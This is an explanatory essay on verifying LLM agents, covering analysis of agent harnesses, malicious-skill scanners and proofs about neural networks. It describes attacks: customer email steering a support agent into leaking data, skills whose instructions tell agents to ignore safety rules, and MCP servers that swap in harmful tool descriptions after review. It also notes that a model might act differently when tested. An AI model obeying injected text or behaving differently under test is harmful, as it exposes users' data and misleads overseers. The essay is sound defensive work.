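# Static review and runtime verification for software that chooses its own control flow

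## What changes when a model chooses the next step

Software assurance means gathering evidence that a program does what its owners require and avoids what they forbid. Reviewers read the source code, analysis tools derive facts from the code without running it, engineers prove theorems about it, and testers run it on chosen inputs. These methods were developed for programs whose authors had specified every step in advance, along with the conditions for taking it. The order in which a program carries out its steps is called its control flow. In conventional software, a reader can work out the possible control flows from the source code.

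This is much harder with an agent, a program in which a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) repeatedly picks an action and receives the result before picking the next. The model has no direct access to a mailbox or a bank account. It produces tool calls, which are requests for ordinary code to run a named operation with given arguments. That code, called the harness, calls the model, runs the tools and passes back the results.

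### The agent loop

Suppose a shop refunds goods that customers send back. A conventional program for the job might contain these lines:

```
order = lookup_order(request.order_id)
if order.returned and request_approval(order) == "granted":
    issue_refund(order)
    send_email(request.sender, "Your refund is on its way.")
else:
    send_email(request.sender, "We cannot refund this order.")
```

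A reviewer can list all three paths through this code: the goods have not come back, the goods have come back and staff refuse the refund, or the goods have come back and staff approve it. Only the third path leads to a refund, and the approval always comes first. The customer's request affects which path the program takes, but no request can add a path or move the refund ahead of the approval.

An agent for the same job looks quite different. This pseudocode adapts the loop in Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a page of documentation for the company's agent library:

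```
trace = [task]
for step in range(MAX_STEPS):
    action = model(trace)            # the model picks the next step
    if action.name == "finish":
        return action.answer
    if action.name in TOOLS:
        result = TOOLS[action.name](action.arguments)
    else:
        result = "no such tool"
    trace = trace + [action, result]
return "stopped at the step limit"
```

On each pass, the harness gives the model the whole record so far, receives one action, carries it out and appends the result to the record. Any programmer can review this code in a minute or two, but the word "refund" does not appear in it. Its control flow allows any tool to follow any other, so six tools and ten steps give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences of tool calls, before counting the different arguments each call may carry. An analyst who knows only this source code has to assume that the tools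 may be called in any order.

The harness is like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Reviewers may find no faults in an interpreter and still learn nothing about the scripts people will run on it. In an agent, the model writes the script one line at a time during the run.

In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) similarly argue that an agent's "program" is spread across prompts, tools, memories, workflows and execution traces. They think most ideas from programming-language research still apply to agents, but they name three assumptions that do not carry over cleanly. First, the object under analysis may change during the run, because an agent can revise its own memory, plans or generated code. Second, the basic terms in a requirement may have no fixed test. Their example is whether food is rotten, which may depend on a fallible model's judgement. Third, a single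 run may yield several different event logs, so two checkers reading different logs can disagree about whether the agent broke a rule.

### Four degrees of freedom

The extent of these problems depends on how much of the control flow developers hand to the model. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* separates workflows, which follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Hugging Face instead treats agency as a spectrum. Marking four points along that spectrum helps with assurance.

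In a fixed workflow, the code sets every step and the model only supplies content. The shop's conventional program would become a fixed workflow if a model wrote the text of the two emails. Its paths would stay the same, and only the text of the emails would be uncertain.

A routing workflow lets the model choose among branches that a programmer has written. For example, the model might sort incoming messages into refund requests, technical questions and general questions, and ordinary code then handles each kind. An analyst can cover every run by treating the model's choice as arbitrary and checking every branch, even though nobody can predict which branch a given message will trigger.

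In the pseudocode above, the model calls tools in an open-ended loop. Developers still define the available actions, but the model decides their order, number and arguments. Anthropic recommends this design for open-ended problems where developers cannot predict the number of steps.

Finally, a code agent writes programs and the harness runs them. One action may now contain loops and branches, define a new tool, or start another agent. This is useful to developers because code lets a model nest and reuse operations in a way that single tool calls do not. However, a reviewer can no longer tell from the tool list what a step can do, because only the environment in which the code runs limits it.

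Many of the agents that companies deploy have been fairly restricted. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use. Of these deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened, and the researchers concluded that organisations deliberately give up capability to keep control. The data come from April to November 2025, and the sample leans toward the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence, and agents may well have gained more freedom since.

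### A support agent and three rules

One example can carry most of the questions that follow. The shop replaces its refund program with an open-loop agent that answers customers' email. Customer support is one of two uses that Anthropic singles out as promising, with refunds among the actions that such an agent might take. This one has six tools:

- `read_inbox` returns new messages.
- `lookup_order` returns the customer record attached to an order.
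- `request_approval` asks a member of staff to approve a refund for a particular order, and returns the decision.
- `issue_refund` sends the money.
- `send_email` sends a message to any address.
- `delete_record` permanently removes a customer record.

The shop sets three rules, a rule being a requirement that runs of the agent must satisfy:

- R1: no refund without an earlier approval for that order.
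- R2: no email to an outside address after the agent has read customer records.
- R3: the agent eventually answers every request.

In R2, an outside address is one that belongs neither to the shop nor to the customer whose request the agent is working on. If the customer's address counted as outside, the agent could never look up an order and then reply, and R2 would conflict with R3 on almost every request.

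Two features of this set-up will cause trouble. First, anyone can write to the inbox, and the text of each message goes into the record the model uses to choose its next action. Second, the rules cover only what their authors thought to write down, and none mentions `delete_record`, so an agent could erase the shop's entire customer database and still comply with all three.

### Traces and kinds of rule

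A trace is the recorded sequence of actions and observations in one run. Suppose the agent reads the inbox, looks up order 117 and refunds it. This trace breaks R1 at its last action. It would have complied if the agent had called `request_approval` for order 117 and received a yes before issuing the refund.

Formally, a rule of this kind is a set of traces, namely the ones it allows. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that the field still uses. They treat every run as an infinite sequence of states, and extend a run that ends by repeating its last state forever. Write σ for a complete run, σᵢ for its first i states, and P for the set of allowed runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P satisfies

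∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

When a safety property is violated, there is some point i after which no continuation β can undo the violation. R1 is a safety property because once the money has gone out without approval, approving it later does not meet the requirement for prior approval. R2 is also a safety property, and it has the same form as an example in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), which forbids a system from writing to the network after reading from a file.

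A liveness property requires that something happen eventually. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation that satisfies the rule:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

R3 fits this definition. However long a customer has waited, an answer could still arrive, so no finite trace can violate the rule. Adding a deadline, as in "The agent answers every request within 24 hours", makes it a safety property, because the failure can be observed once a request has gone unanswered for 24 hours.

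Alpern and Schneider also proved that every set of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The agent holds back the refund until approval arrives, and approval does arrive" combines one of each. The liveness part is needed because, as Hillel Wayne points out in his newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A support agent that never acts complies with R1 and R2 but is useless because it fails R3.

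Some requirements are hyperproperties, which are rules about a set of runs compared with each other. An example is "the reply to one customer does not depend on what is in other customers' records." One trace is not enough to check this, because the check also depends on what the agent would have written if those records had been different. Clarkson and Schneider, who coined the term, found that all the information-flow requirements they investigated were hyperproperties. A limit on average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also includes requirements about knowledge and robustness.

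R2 is a rough substitute for a hyperproperty. The shop wants to keep customer data from leaking, and R2 tries to prevent this by forbidding a certain order of events. R2 is therefore easy to check, but it blocks harmless outside emails and doesn't stop one customer's details from appearing in a reply to another.

A hyperproperty that holds for a system can also fail when a model narrows down what the system does. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the requirement that they be independent of secrets. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original was allowed to do, but it violates the requirement. If R1 holds for every sequence of actions that a harness permits, it holds for whichever of those sequences a particular model produces, whereas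 a confidentiality requirement can hold for the full set of permitted sequences and fail for the subset that the model produces.

An analysis is sound if it misses no violation, and complete if every violation it reports is real. An analysis that raises an alarm for any open-loop agent with `issue_refund` on its tool list is sound for R1, but nearly worthless because it cannot distinguish agents that violate the rule from those that do not. Testing that reports only the unapproved refunds observed in trials is complete, but may miss other violations. Sound analyses usually over-approximate, meaning that they examine a model of the program that includes every possible run and some impossible ones. For an open loop, this model allows a very wide range of runs, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

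### What each method examines, and when

Code review and static analysis take place before the run. For an agent, they can find real faults in the harness, tool definitions, prompts and configuration. Barke and Murali give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to issue refunds even though none of its tools can show whether the goods have come back. A reviewer can see without running the agent that this will go wrong. Where developers have written the workflow as a graph of steps, tools can check the graph too, as *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

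Formal verification also comes before the run, and aims for a mathematical guarantee that covers all runs. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) distinguish theorem proving, which people mostly do by hand, as in mathematics, from model checking, in which a program examines every computation of a system, usually one with finitely many states. They note that the result often applies to a model of the system, and the implementation may behave slightly differently. Whoever builds such a model of an agent has to decide how to represent the agent's language model.

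A dry run is a trial execution in an isolated or simulated environment, before or instead of a real run. It produces actual traces of the agent's behaviour, including the language model's choices, which neither review nor proofs about the harness provide. But time and money limit the number of traces, and a simulated environment, such as a test inbox, may differ from the real one.

A runtime monitor checks software as it runs. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, and they argue that it needs at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For R1, the verdict is inconclusive until an unapproved refund occurs and false from then on. For R3, it is always inconclusive, because any trace so far could still end up satisfying or violating the requirement. A monitor needs no model of the system, so it can check a language model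 whose inner workings nobody understands. Its task is also easier than a model checker's, because it checks one trace rather than all of them. But it covers less, and *Agentproof* objects that a monitor detects a violation only when the agent takes the offending path.

A monitor performs enforcement if it can also stop, change or delay an action before it takes effect. Barke and Murali sketch a hypothetical example. The agent proposes to refund $127 for an order, but the monitor blocks the call because its record shows that the customer has not yet shipped the goods back. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return. There is an exact theory of which rules a monitor can enforce this way.

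None of these methods is enough alone, and research on combining them for agents is young. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies that check agents before, during or after execution. It found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the original requirements and compatible with getting the work done. The practical question for the shop is therefore which claims about its support agent it can establish before the agent runs, which it can establish only during the run, and which it cannot establish at all.

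## Reviewing an agent's code before it runs

To check whether a program can break a rule, a reviewer usually starts by mapping its possible paths in a standard diagram called a control-flow graph. Each node is a stretch of code that runs straight through, and each arrow leads to a stretch that may run next. In the shop's conventional refund program, the graph splits at the `if`, with one branch leading to `issue_refund` and the other to the rejection email.

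A call graph is coarser than a control-flow graph because its nodes are whole functions. An arrow from one function to another means the first may call the second. Analysts use the call graph to find every function that can reach a sensitive one such as `issue_refund`, even through several intermediate calls. They then read the control-flow graphs of those functions to see what has to happen before the call.

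To check R1 (no refund without an earlier approval for that order) on these graphs, the analyst deletes the arrow that the program follows when staff grant approval, then searches the graph from the start. If the search no longer reaches `issue_refund`, every path to a refund uses the deleted arrow. The conventional program passes this test, so R1 holds for every customer and every message.

### Why analysers over-approximate

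No tool can answer such questions exactly for all programs. If an analyser could always determine whether a program ever issues a refund, we could use it to determine whether any program Q that contains no refunds finishes. We would write a new program that runs Q and then issues a refund. The new program issues a refund if and only if Q finishes, so analysing it would tell us whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953 with Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide a question about what programs compute unless the answer is the same for every program.

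Analysers handle this problem by over-approximating. A typical one assumes that both branches of every `if` can run, whatever the condition, so it raises a false alarm about a refund behind the condition `1 > 2`. But if it finds no path to a refund, no real run can reach one, because its graph covers every real run.

This reasoning works only if the call graph includes every possible call. The agent's harness calls tools through a table, in the line `TOOLS[action.name](action.arguments)`, and the source code does not determine which tool that line will call. A sound call graph therefore needs an arrow from that line to every tool in the table.

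Rice's theorem is a smaller obstacle for agents than it might seem. The shop's harness stops after a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes if each model call and tool call returns or times out. If messages also have a maximum length, the number of possible runs is finite, and a computer could in principle check them all, but in practice there are far too many. The code also lacks the information that would narrow them down, because the model's choices depend on billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet read as a set of rules.

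### The open loop as a graph

With a limit of 15 steps, the support agent's six tools allow 6¹⁵ call sequences, or about 4.7 × 10¹¹. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than five days.

Fortunately, an analyst can check R1 without listing the call orders. For any one order, the only thing that matters about the past is whether staff have approved the refund. A finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads events, can keep track of this with three states:

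- *Waiting*: staff have not approved a refund.
- *Approved*: staff have approved it.
- *Violated*: a refund went out while the automaton was waiting.

An approval moves the automaton from waiting to approved. A refund moves it from waiting to violated, and it never leaves that state. All other events leave it where it is.

The analyst then combines the agent's graph with the automaton to form a product graph, in which each node pairs a position in the agent's graph with a state of the automaton. The agent's graph has seven positions (the start and the six tools) and the automaton has three states, so there are at most 21 pairs to search. The graph does not show how staff will answer a request for approval, so the search tries both answers.

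For the open loop, this search finds a violation at the first step, because the agent may call `issue_refund` immediately. It would report the same violation for any open-loop agent with a refund tool.

The shop can change the answer by moving the approval check into the tool:

```
def issue_refund(order_id):
    if not approvals.granted(order_id):
        return "refused: no approval on record"
    send_money(order_id)
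```

The model can still call `issue_refund` at any time, but without an approval the call returns a refusal and no money moves. If the automaton now tracks `send_money`, it cannot enter the violated state, even if a customer's message has tricked the model. The reviewer must confirm that only staff approval can add an entry to the approvals table, and that no other tool can reach `send_money`. Developers can also prove such harness code correct.

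### Agentproof and declared workflows

Static analysis has more to work with when developers declare a workflow. In a framework such as LangGraph, they write the steps as nodes and the permitted transitions as edges. *Agentproof* extracts this graph automatically from LangGraph and three other frameworks (CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). It labels each node by kind, such as a tool, a model call, a human review or a router, which is a step that picks the next branch. It then runs six structural checks:

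- The start leads to every exit.
- Every node that a run can reach leads to some exit, so no run gets trapped in a cycle.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge out of a router carries a "conditional" label.
- The graph contains a human step.
- Every tool node names its tools.

When a check fails, the verifier prints a path that shows the problem.

A stricter version of the check for a human step comes close to R1. It removes all human steps from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path avoids human review. This version is still weaker than R1 because a path that includes a human step passes the check even if the human says no. And in a workflow that loops, an approval for order 117 would also cover a refund for order 118, because the graph contains no order numbers.

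*Agentproof* also checks rules about the order of events, using the same product of graph and automaton. Developers write these rules in a small language with seven forms, such as "this tool never runs" or "after A, B must follow before A happens again". None of the forms directly expresses "no refund before an approval". This limitation matters for one of the paper's sample rules, which requires an approval to follow each deployment of new software. A workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards would comply.

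The researchers tested the system on 18 small workflows that they wrote themselves and seeded with typical defects, so the results do not show how common such defects are in deployed agents. The system found structural defects in five workflows (27%, rounded down) and found that ten (55%) had no human step. In one email-sorting workflow, no edge led from the step that drafted ordinary replies to the step that sent them, so those replies would never have gone out. The researchers got a more informative result by checking 15 rules both on the product and on ten random runs of each workflow. The product search found a missing human review that the random runs had not exposed.

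The structural checks are fast enough, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes, when the test workflows had at most 12. The extraction step is a bigger concern because, in LangGraph, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would misclassify a step called `manager_signoff` as a model call, and it might count a model step called `humanize_reply` as human review. The researchers also did not measure how many false alarms come from branches that a router would never take.

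These checks require a declared graph that does not change. A framework might represent the shop's open loop as one model node and one tool node with arrows in both directions, which does not show the order of the tool calls. Some frameworks also let a program add agents or change transitions while it runs. Results for the old graph do not apply to the new one, so developers must repeat the checks after every change or forbid changes. A verifier can still check agents that commit to a plan before they start, because the plan provides a fixed graph.

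### Recovering the graph from source code

Where developers have not declared a workflow, an analyser can try to reconstruct the possible calls from the source code. An ordinary call graph is not enough for this, because it may have no arrow from an agent to its tools. For example, a developer might create an agent with `Agent(tools=[web_search])`. No line of the program calls `web_search`, because the framework calls it later, when the model outputs a request for it.

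*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes what 143 constructs in five frameworks do, and its analyser uses those descriptions to build a graph that includes the missing arrows. The graph has three layers. The first records which prompts, models, tools and memories belong to each agent. The second shows where control can pass, including from one agent to another, and marks any approval needed to use a tool. The third shows where information can flow.

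The researchers used these graphs to search for paths through which text from a prompt can influence what an agent passes to a tool with serious side effects. They analysed 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and found 4,357 such paths in 238 of them. The most common side effect, found in 129 projects, was sending data outside the system. The shop's agent currently has the same weakness, because a customer's message reaches the model and `send_email` accepts any address and text that the model supplies.

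Two authors then inspected 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but ended in something less dangerous than reported, such as a read-only database query or a restricted calculator. They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found that the analyser had missed risks in nine of them. Most of these nine used custom wrappers or attached their tools while running. A clean report therefore does not prove that an agent is safe, even though Wang, Hou and colleagues designed the analysis to over-approximate.

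Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, works backwards from dangerous operations. Of three tools that run a shell command, one might pass the model's text straight to the shell, another might replace that text with a constant, and a third might accept only commands on an approved list. A scanner that only looks for shell commands would treat all three alike. Cui's system, AgentSecGraph, records whether outside input can influence the command and whether any guard is visible.

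Across 67 repositories, it found 23,866 operations for a reviewer to examine, most of which may be harmless. It found evidence of outside influence for 41% of them and a possible guard for 13%. In separate controlled tests, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities under the test conditions because of existing protections or limits on use.

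AgentSecGraph found evidence of outside influence for 84% of operations that write files, but for only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser operations. The gap may partly reflect real differences between the operations, but it also suggests that the method works best on the parts of an agent that most resemble conventional software.

### Loops that only the model can end

Reviewers also need to check that an agent will stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) study "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent can keep calling models or tools with no effective limit. In one open-source project, Bisheng, the loop ends only when the model replies without asking for another tool. Each round adds to the message history, which makes the next call more expensive.

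The researchers' analyser, IAL-Scan, therefore does not count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit. It also checks whether a limit covers the whole loop. For example, a cap of ten turns on one agent does not limit the total number of turns if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent until an evaluator accepts the result.

In 6,549 repositories, the static part of IAL-Scan flagged 340 loops. A language model, GPT-5.5, filtered these down to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The six false alarms were loops with a working limit that was hard to see, such as a framework's default setting. Retries with no cap were the most common problem. For instance, in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a blueprint, if the model returns an empty reply, the code asks for "a real output" and tries again, with no limit.

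The language model was less dependable than the static analysis, which flagged the same 340 loops in all three runs. When the model filtered those loops, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A general coding agent based on the same model did worse, finding 50 of the 68 with three minutes per project. Hou and colleagues also found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, but they looked only at the 264 projects where it had flagged something, so the total number of misses is unknown.

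The shop's harness limits the length of each run, because `for step in range(MAX_STEPS)` covers every model call and tool call. But this limit conflicts with R3, the rule that the agent eventually answers every request, because the harness stops without writing to the customer when the agent runs out of steps. The model can also choose "finish" before it has sent a reply. A reviewer can spot both problems in the code and have the harness pass any unanswered request to a member of staff.

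### Reviewing prompts and skills

Much of what steers an agent is written in prose. Developers write prompts, and each tool comes with a description that helps the model decide when to use it. Many agents also load skills, which are installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts attached.

Reviewers can check some of this text against the rest of the system. Barke and Murali suggest looking for contradictions, missing values and vague orders such as "resolve the issue", which leave the model to decide how much evidence it needs. They would also check that each argument of a tool call has a legitimate source, so that the model does not have to invent it. An order number, for example, should come from the customer or an earlier tool call. These checks can find gaps, but they cannot show how a model will respond to the text. Models may respond differently to the same prompt,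 so a new model can change the agent's behaviour even if every file stays the same.

Skills can also have malicious authors. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) distinguishes attacks in a skill's scripts from attacks in its written instructions. A skill that looks like a simple calculator might contain a script that gives an attacker control of the user's computer, or its instructions might tell the agent to ignore its safety rules. The researchers found 814 suspicious skills in one registry of 25,187 and confirmed 21 as malicious.

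Several groups tested scanners for malicious skills in 2026, with very different results. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public sources into a benchmark of 9,740 skills and held back three sources entirely to test detectors on unfamiliar material. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyande, 2026) used skills labelled by human reviewers. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 140 skills, and *Scan Before You Install* (2026) introduced a new scanner.

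| Test | Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Classifier trained on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Cisco's scanner | 10 of 65 | 0 of 13 |
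| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco's scanner | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| *Scan Before You Install* | Its own scanner | 95.1% | 7.1% |

Cisco's scanner caught from 2.5% to 91% of malicious skills in tests that used different samples and settings. Wang, Liu and colleagues, for example, gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, without its scripts, and counted only Cisco's most severe alerts. Across most of the table, detectors either miss many malicious skills or flag many harmless ones.

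The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* is an exception, and its results show that a scanner can have a high catch rate without many false alarms. But the results come from the scanner's own developers, and performance can fall sharply on unfamiliar sources. The word-frequency classifier flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when its training and test skills came from the same sources, but 62.4% when the test skills came from sources absent from its training data.

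Even a good scanner would leave reviewers with many false alarms to check. If the 21 confirmed malicious skills were the only malicious ones among the registry's 25,187, a scanner with the error rates in the last row would catch about 20 of them and flag about 1,800 harmless skills. Running the skills can help separate the malicious from the harmless. *SkillSentry* (2026) flagged only 4.2% of harmless skills by checking what each skill did, whereas scanners that used language models to judge the text or code flagged 43% to 54% on the same benchmark.

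These studies do not measure how well human reviewers would do. Etteib and colleagues treat the reviewers' verdicts as the correct answers and leave out cases on which the reviewers disagreed, so the results cannot show the reviewers' mistakes. Wang, Liu and colleagues found 34 skills that some sources had labelled malicious and others harmless, which is some indirect evidence that labelling skills is hard.

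### Changes after approval

A reviewer's approval applies only to the text as it was on the day of the review. Many agents get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and a server's operator can change its tools at any time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, describes an attack in which a server passes a security review and then replaces its tool descriptions with harmful ones. When the catalogue appeared in March 2026, the software that connects agents to these servers did not alert users to such changes.

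It is hard to say how often tools change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the descriptions of servers in an MCP registry for 89 days. Only 8.6% of the 19,099 servers' descriptions changed in that time, according to a summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of the tools themselves and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. The two results are compatible because a tool can change without leaving a trace in the registry, which does not keep versions of tool definitions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026).

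When reviewers approve a prompt, skill or tool description, the harness can store a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if the text does. It can then refuse to load any text whose hash does not match. This would not detect a server that changes its code but not its description. To prevent that, the shop would have to run its own copy of the server at a fixed version.

### What the shop can establish before launch

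Static review can still support strong claims about the support agent, especially if the shop redesigns some of its tools. The simplest claim is about which operations the agent can reach. The agent does not need to delete customer records to answer email, so the shop can remove `delete_record`. If the call graph then has no other route to the deletion code, no run can delete a record through the harness. Removing a tool would not give the same guarantee for a code agent, which can do whatever its environment permits.

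Reviewers can also establish that some checks are unavoidable. The approval check inside `issue_refund` is one such check, and it enforces R1. For R2, which forbids emails to outside addresses after the agent has read customer records, the shop could replace `send_email` with a tool that only replies to the customer whose request the agent is handling. The harness would fill in the address, so the model could not choose another. R2 would then hold in every run, although the agent could no longer write to a supplier or a courier.

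Finally, the step limit guarantees that each run ends after at most 15 steps, as long as the model and tool calls return. If the harness passes unanswered requests to staff, no customer's request is lost when a run ends. These claims hold for any model, but only while the harness and tool code stay as reviewed. They also don't cover what the emails say, so the agent could still promise a refund that staff have refused, or include one customer's details in a reply to another.

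## Proofs about the model and about the code around it

The approval check inside the shop's `issue_refund` tool is a few lines long, and developers can write down exactly what it should do and prove that it does so. The language model that decides when to call the tool is also a mathematical function, and its learned numbers are fixed after training, so in principle people can prove theorems about it too. In practice, proofs about code became much easier to produce during 2026, while proofs about language models remain infeasible for almost everything the shop cares about.

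### Proving facts about a neural network

Neural network verification starts from a region of inputs X and a region of acceptable outputs Y. For a network f, the aim is to prove

∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs only slightly, in each pixel, from a photo of a stop sign, and Y every output that ranks "stop sign" first. A proof covers every image in X, whereas testers could try a million of them and still miss one that the network misclassifies. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs, because a network of this kind performs a fixed series of arithmetic operations on each input.

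A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the main technique, bound propagation:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output y is the sum of two ReLU neurons' outputs, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each point in the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The claim is true because the two neurons are never active together, but the method misses this because it tracks each neuron's range separately.

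Linear bound propagation keeps more information by bounding each neuron with a straight line. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the claim.

In larger networks even the straight lines are often too loose, so verifiers split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If we split the example at zero, only one neuron is active in each half, and simple intervals are enough to show that y ≤ 1. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. A verifier can also turn the network into a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each undecided neuron, and use a general-purpose solver to search for an input that breaks the claim. The claim holds if the solver proves that no such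 input exists.

### How large the networks are

The field holds an annual competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report drew eight teams in 2025. Eleven teams took part the next year, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs them on graphics processors. These are some of the networks that the organisers set:

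| Task | Parameters (learned numbers) | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generating images of a road | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The table shows what the tools had to attempt, and they cannot always prove all of it. Difficulty also depends not only on the number of parameters. For example, the image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary.

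The vision transformers are the most relevant to agents because most language models are also transformers. Transformers are hard to verify partly because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. A language model with 76 billion parameters would be a million times the size of the largest vision transformer in the table.

Another approach is to work out how a network does its job and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. Running a model on every possible list proves its exact accuracy, but the number of lists soon becomes unmanageable. Studying the models' internal workings led to much shorter proofs, though these generally guaranteed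 a lower accuracy. Small approximation errors also added up, which suggests the method would have difficulty with models that have many more layers.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Most do not produce a proof that a separate program could check. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards only ten for a correct one. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, had an AI coding agent write it over two months. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, while computers run them with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. Two of the tools also offer a statistical method that handles large networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

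### No theorem for "this refund is legitimate"

Faster verifiers would still need a theorem to prove. For images, "every pixel changes by at most a little" is a reasonable substitute for "the picture still shows the same thing". A similar condition for text is much harder to find. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Yet customers can ask for the same refund in many ways that share hardly any tokens.

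Defining the acceptable outputs is no easier. Two customers could send identical messages saying that they have returned their goods when only one of them has. Only one refund would be legitimate, and no function of the message alone can determine which. The model would need a reliable record of the return, and the theorem would have to describe how that record relates to events in a warehouse.

Some requirements do have an exact definition over tokens, but if a rule is precise enough to prove about a model, ordinary code can usually check it. For example, the shop could require that the model never output a call to `issue_refund` unless `request_approval` has already returned a yes for that order. Nobody knows how to prove this about a large language model, but the proof is unnecessary because the harness can look up the approval before it sends any money.

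### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want proof to be the basis for trusting powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

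One argument for this framework is that testers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, and attackers can look for the cases they missed. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A proof covers every situation that the world model allows, including those that nobody thought to test.

The framework also does not require anyone to understand the inside of a neural network. A model could propose a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. Finding the proof may be difficult, but an untrusted model can do it because checking the proof is mechanical. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

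Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the approximations and measurements behind it. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine never produces anything harmful would require predicting what any DNA sequence could do in a human body, which is far beyond current biology. The social world may be even harder to model, because people change their behaviour to exploit whatever the model leaves out.

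Defenders reply that a world model does not have to be exact. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using simplified models with safety margins, and a world model can likewise include a wide range of possibilities where knowledge is poor. A proof can also cover a narrower claim, such as that the DNA machine refuses any sequence not on an approved list, which requires no theory of the human body. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

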